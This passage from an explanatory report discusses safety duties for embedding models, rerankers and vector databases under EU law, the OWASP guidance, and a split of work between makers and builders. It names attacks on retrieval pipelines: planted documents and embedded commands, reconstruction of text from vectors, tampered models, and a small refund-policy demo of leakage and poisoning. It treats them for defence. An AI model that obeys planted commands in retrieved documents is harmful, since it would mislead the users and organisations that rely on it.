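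The example shows why a weak safeguard in a widely used part can still be worthwhile, although the 80% is a guess and retrieving a harmful passage isn't the same as causing harm. The safeguard would have to interfere very little with legitimate use, because it would also affect every moderator and toxicologist who searches with that model. Any gap in it would also be present in every product that uses the model.

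Vendors of vector databases and search services can also protect many products at once, without changing any model. Their software could reject any search without a verified user identity. A builder who forgot to set up permissions would then see an error instead of leaking data. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and it most helps builders who would otherwise do nothing.

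### Does EU law cover an embedding model?

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can either generate language or generate images or video from text.

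Many embedding models could pass the first part. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training data. By that estimate, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would have taken 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.8 × 10²³ operations. An embedding model built from it inherits that total but fails the second part because it outputs a vector.

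The Commission would still count a model that fails the test if the model is exceptionally general and performs a wide range of tasks well. Someone could argue that an embedding model qualifies if it handles text, images, video and audio and is useful for search, sorting and classification. The argument looks weak, because the Commission chose language generation on the grounds that it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. None of the guidelines' worked examples is an embedding model or a reranker. The closest are models for weather forecasting and chess, which the Commission puts outside the rules.

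It is less clear whether the test covers rerankers. One built from a language model may still be able to write text, even if the program around it uses only the probability of "yes," so it could meet both parts of the test. The guidelines exclude a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations because it does only one narrow task, and they would probably exclude a model that can only rank for the same reason. A general chat model remains covered when a builder uses it for ranking.

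A company that turns someone else's language model into an embedding model doesn't usually take on duties for the original either. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, the limit would be 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Training it on 100 million retrieval examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 1% of the original compute.

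Even if the Act fully covered embedding models, it would not require them to avoid harmful passages. Its basic duties concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. Providers must tell the companies that build on their models about intended tasks, acceptable use, capabilities and limitations, though many open models are exempt from this requirement. Only providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce risks. In practice, the exclusion means that a RAG builder may have a right to documentation about the generator but not about the retriever.

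Article 25 of the Act partly fills this gap for high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. It requires a component's supplier to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, and many popular embedding models and rerankers are open.

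The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. The Commission has also said it may revise its approach as the technology changes. According to the FAQ, the Commission enforces the duties for general-purpose models, including with fines, from August 2, 2026.

### Duties that search engines already have

EU law does regulate ranking in one setting, searches for a person's name. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, a man objected that searching his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The Court of Justice ruled that a search engine may have to remove such links from those results, even if the newspaper published the notices lawfully and keeps them online. Other searches may still lead to the same page.

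The duty therefore concerns a particular combination of query and document, and the company can fulfil it exactly with a list of blocked combinations. Retraining an embedding model could not do this, because moving the page's vector away from the man's name would also change its position relative to every other query. Because the person makes a request, the company also doesn't have to discover the problem by reading the page. It then weighs his privacy against the public's interest in finding the information.

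The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, how their service, including its algorithms, contributes to risks such as the spread of illegal content. They must then reduce those risks, and the Act lists changing the algorithms as one way to do so.

Both duties fall on the company that runs the search service. Google also makes its own ranking models, but it has these duties because it operates the search engine. The Digital Services Act's rules for search engines apply to services that in principle search all websites, so they don't cover a company's internal assistant. Still, these laws are a useful precedent because they show that a legislature or court can hold the operator responsible for what a ranking makes easy to find. The operator receives the complaints and can measure the effects.

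### What OWASP asks of builders

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers retrieval in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. The entry lists five risks: unauthorized access, leaks between customers who share a database, reconstruction of the original text from its vector, planted data, and unwanted changes in the generator's behavior. It recommends four measures:

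- Give the vector database access controls, and keep different groups' data separate.
- Accept data only from verified sources, and check it regularly for hidden text and planted material.
- Review and label data when combining it from several sources.
- Keep logs of retrieval that nobody can alter.

All four of OWASP's recommendations fall on whoever runs the document collection. OWASP asks nothing of the embedding model's maker, although the maker could test how much of a text an attacker can reconstruct from its vector. The entry also doesn't cover users who search for harmful material. Its example of changed behavior is a generator that gives less empathetic advice about student debt after retrieving documents, not one that stops refusing harmful requests.

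OWASP (2026) moved the entry from eighth to ninth place in the 2026 edition, published in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the ranking's weight came from a vote by practitioners and one-quarter from a collection of 7,714 real incidents. It also reports that the list advises builders to stop trying to "build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead design the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

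A different entry in the OWASP list, on supply chains, involves makers. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* explains that this entry covers third-party models that an attacker has tampered with or replaced. A builder who downloads an embedding model from a public site should therefore check that the file is the one its maker released.

A small demonstration in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* ("Security issues of vector databases and embeddings"; Eric, 2026) shows why so much of the work falls to builders. It used Google's EmbeddingGemma to search a shared database of invented refund policies from two companies, Alpha and Beta. The question was how many days a customer has to request a refund, and the correct answer for Alpha was 30.

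| Documents in the database | Search limited to Alpha's files? | Top result | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha's real policy | Yes | 30 days (correct) | 0.716 |
| Alpha's real policy and Beta's policy | No | 365 days (Beta's) | 0.805 |
| Alpha's real policy and Beta's policy | Yes | 30 days (correct) | 0.716 |
| Alpha's real policy and an unapproved one | Yes | 180 days (unapproved) | 0.783 |

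The embedding model worked as designed every time. The filter kept out the other company's policy but let the unapproved one through because it had Alpha's label. Eric wrote the two wrong policies to resemble the question, so the results illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. A better embedding model might have changed the scores, but it would still have lacked information about which company was asking and which policy a manager had approved.

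### A division of work

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for safety work on a model apart from any particular use, and "downstream" for safety in the setting where people use it. For retrieval components, safety work could be divided as follows.

| Issue | What the maker can test and disclose | What only the builder can know or decide |
|---|---|---|
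| Harmful requests | How often the component returns harmful passages on a standard test | Who the users are, and whether they have good reason to search for such material |
| Planted documents | How known attacks affect its rankings, and whether it obeys commands in documents | Who may add documents, and whether an attack gets through the whole pipeline |
| Private data | How much text an attacker can reconstruct from a vector | Who may read each file, and where the vectors are stored |
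| Refusals | Which inputs it rejects, and what error it returns | What the user sees when this happens |
| New versions | What changed, including test results | Whether the product's own tests still pass |

A harmful retrieval rate means little without the model's score on ordinary searches, so makers should publish both. They should also name the attacks they tested, since a reranker that resists clumsily written planted text may still rank planted text highly when it reads naturally.

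Makers have little reason to volunteer such figures, which may be why there appear to be none for the leading commercial models. A company that published a harmful retrieval rate of 78% would look worse than a competitor that published nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar problem with language models, whose developers gain little by looking for misuse they can't prevent. They recommend that outside groups lead the testing. That would be fairly easy for embedding models. BehnamGhader and colleagues mostly tested retrievers built by other groups, and the organizations that already rank embedding models by search quality could add a harmful retrieval score to their tables.

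A maker that runs its model as an online service can also watch for abuse, which it can't do once customers have downloaded the model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it's easier to judge an account from hundreds of queries than each query alone. But an embedding service often receives all of a product's queries through the builder's single account, mixed with the documents to be indexed. The maker might notice that a product attracts many questions about explosives, but only the builder could tell whether they all came from one person.
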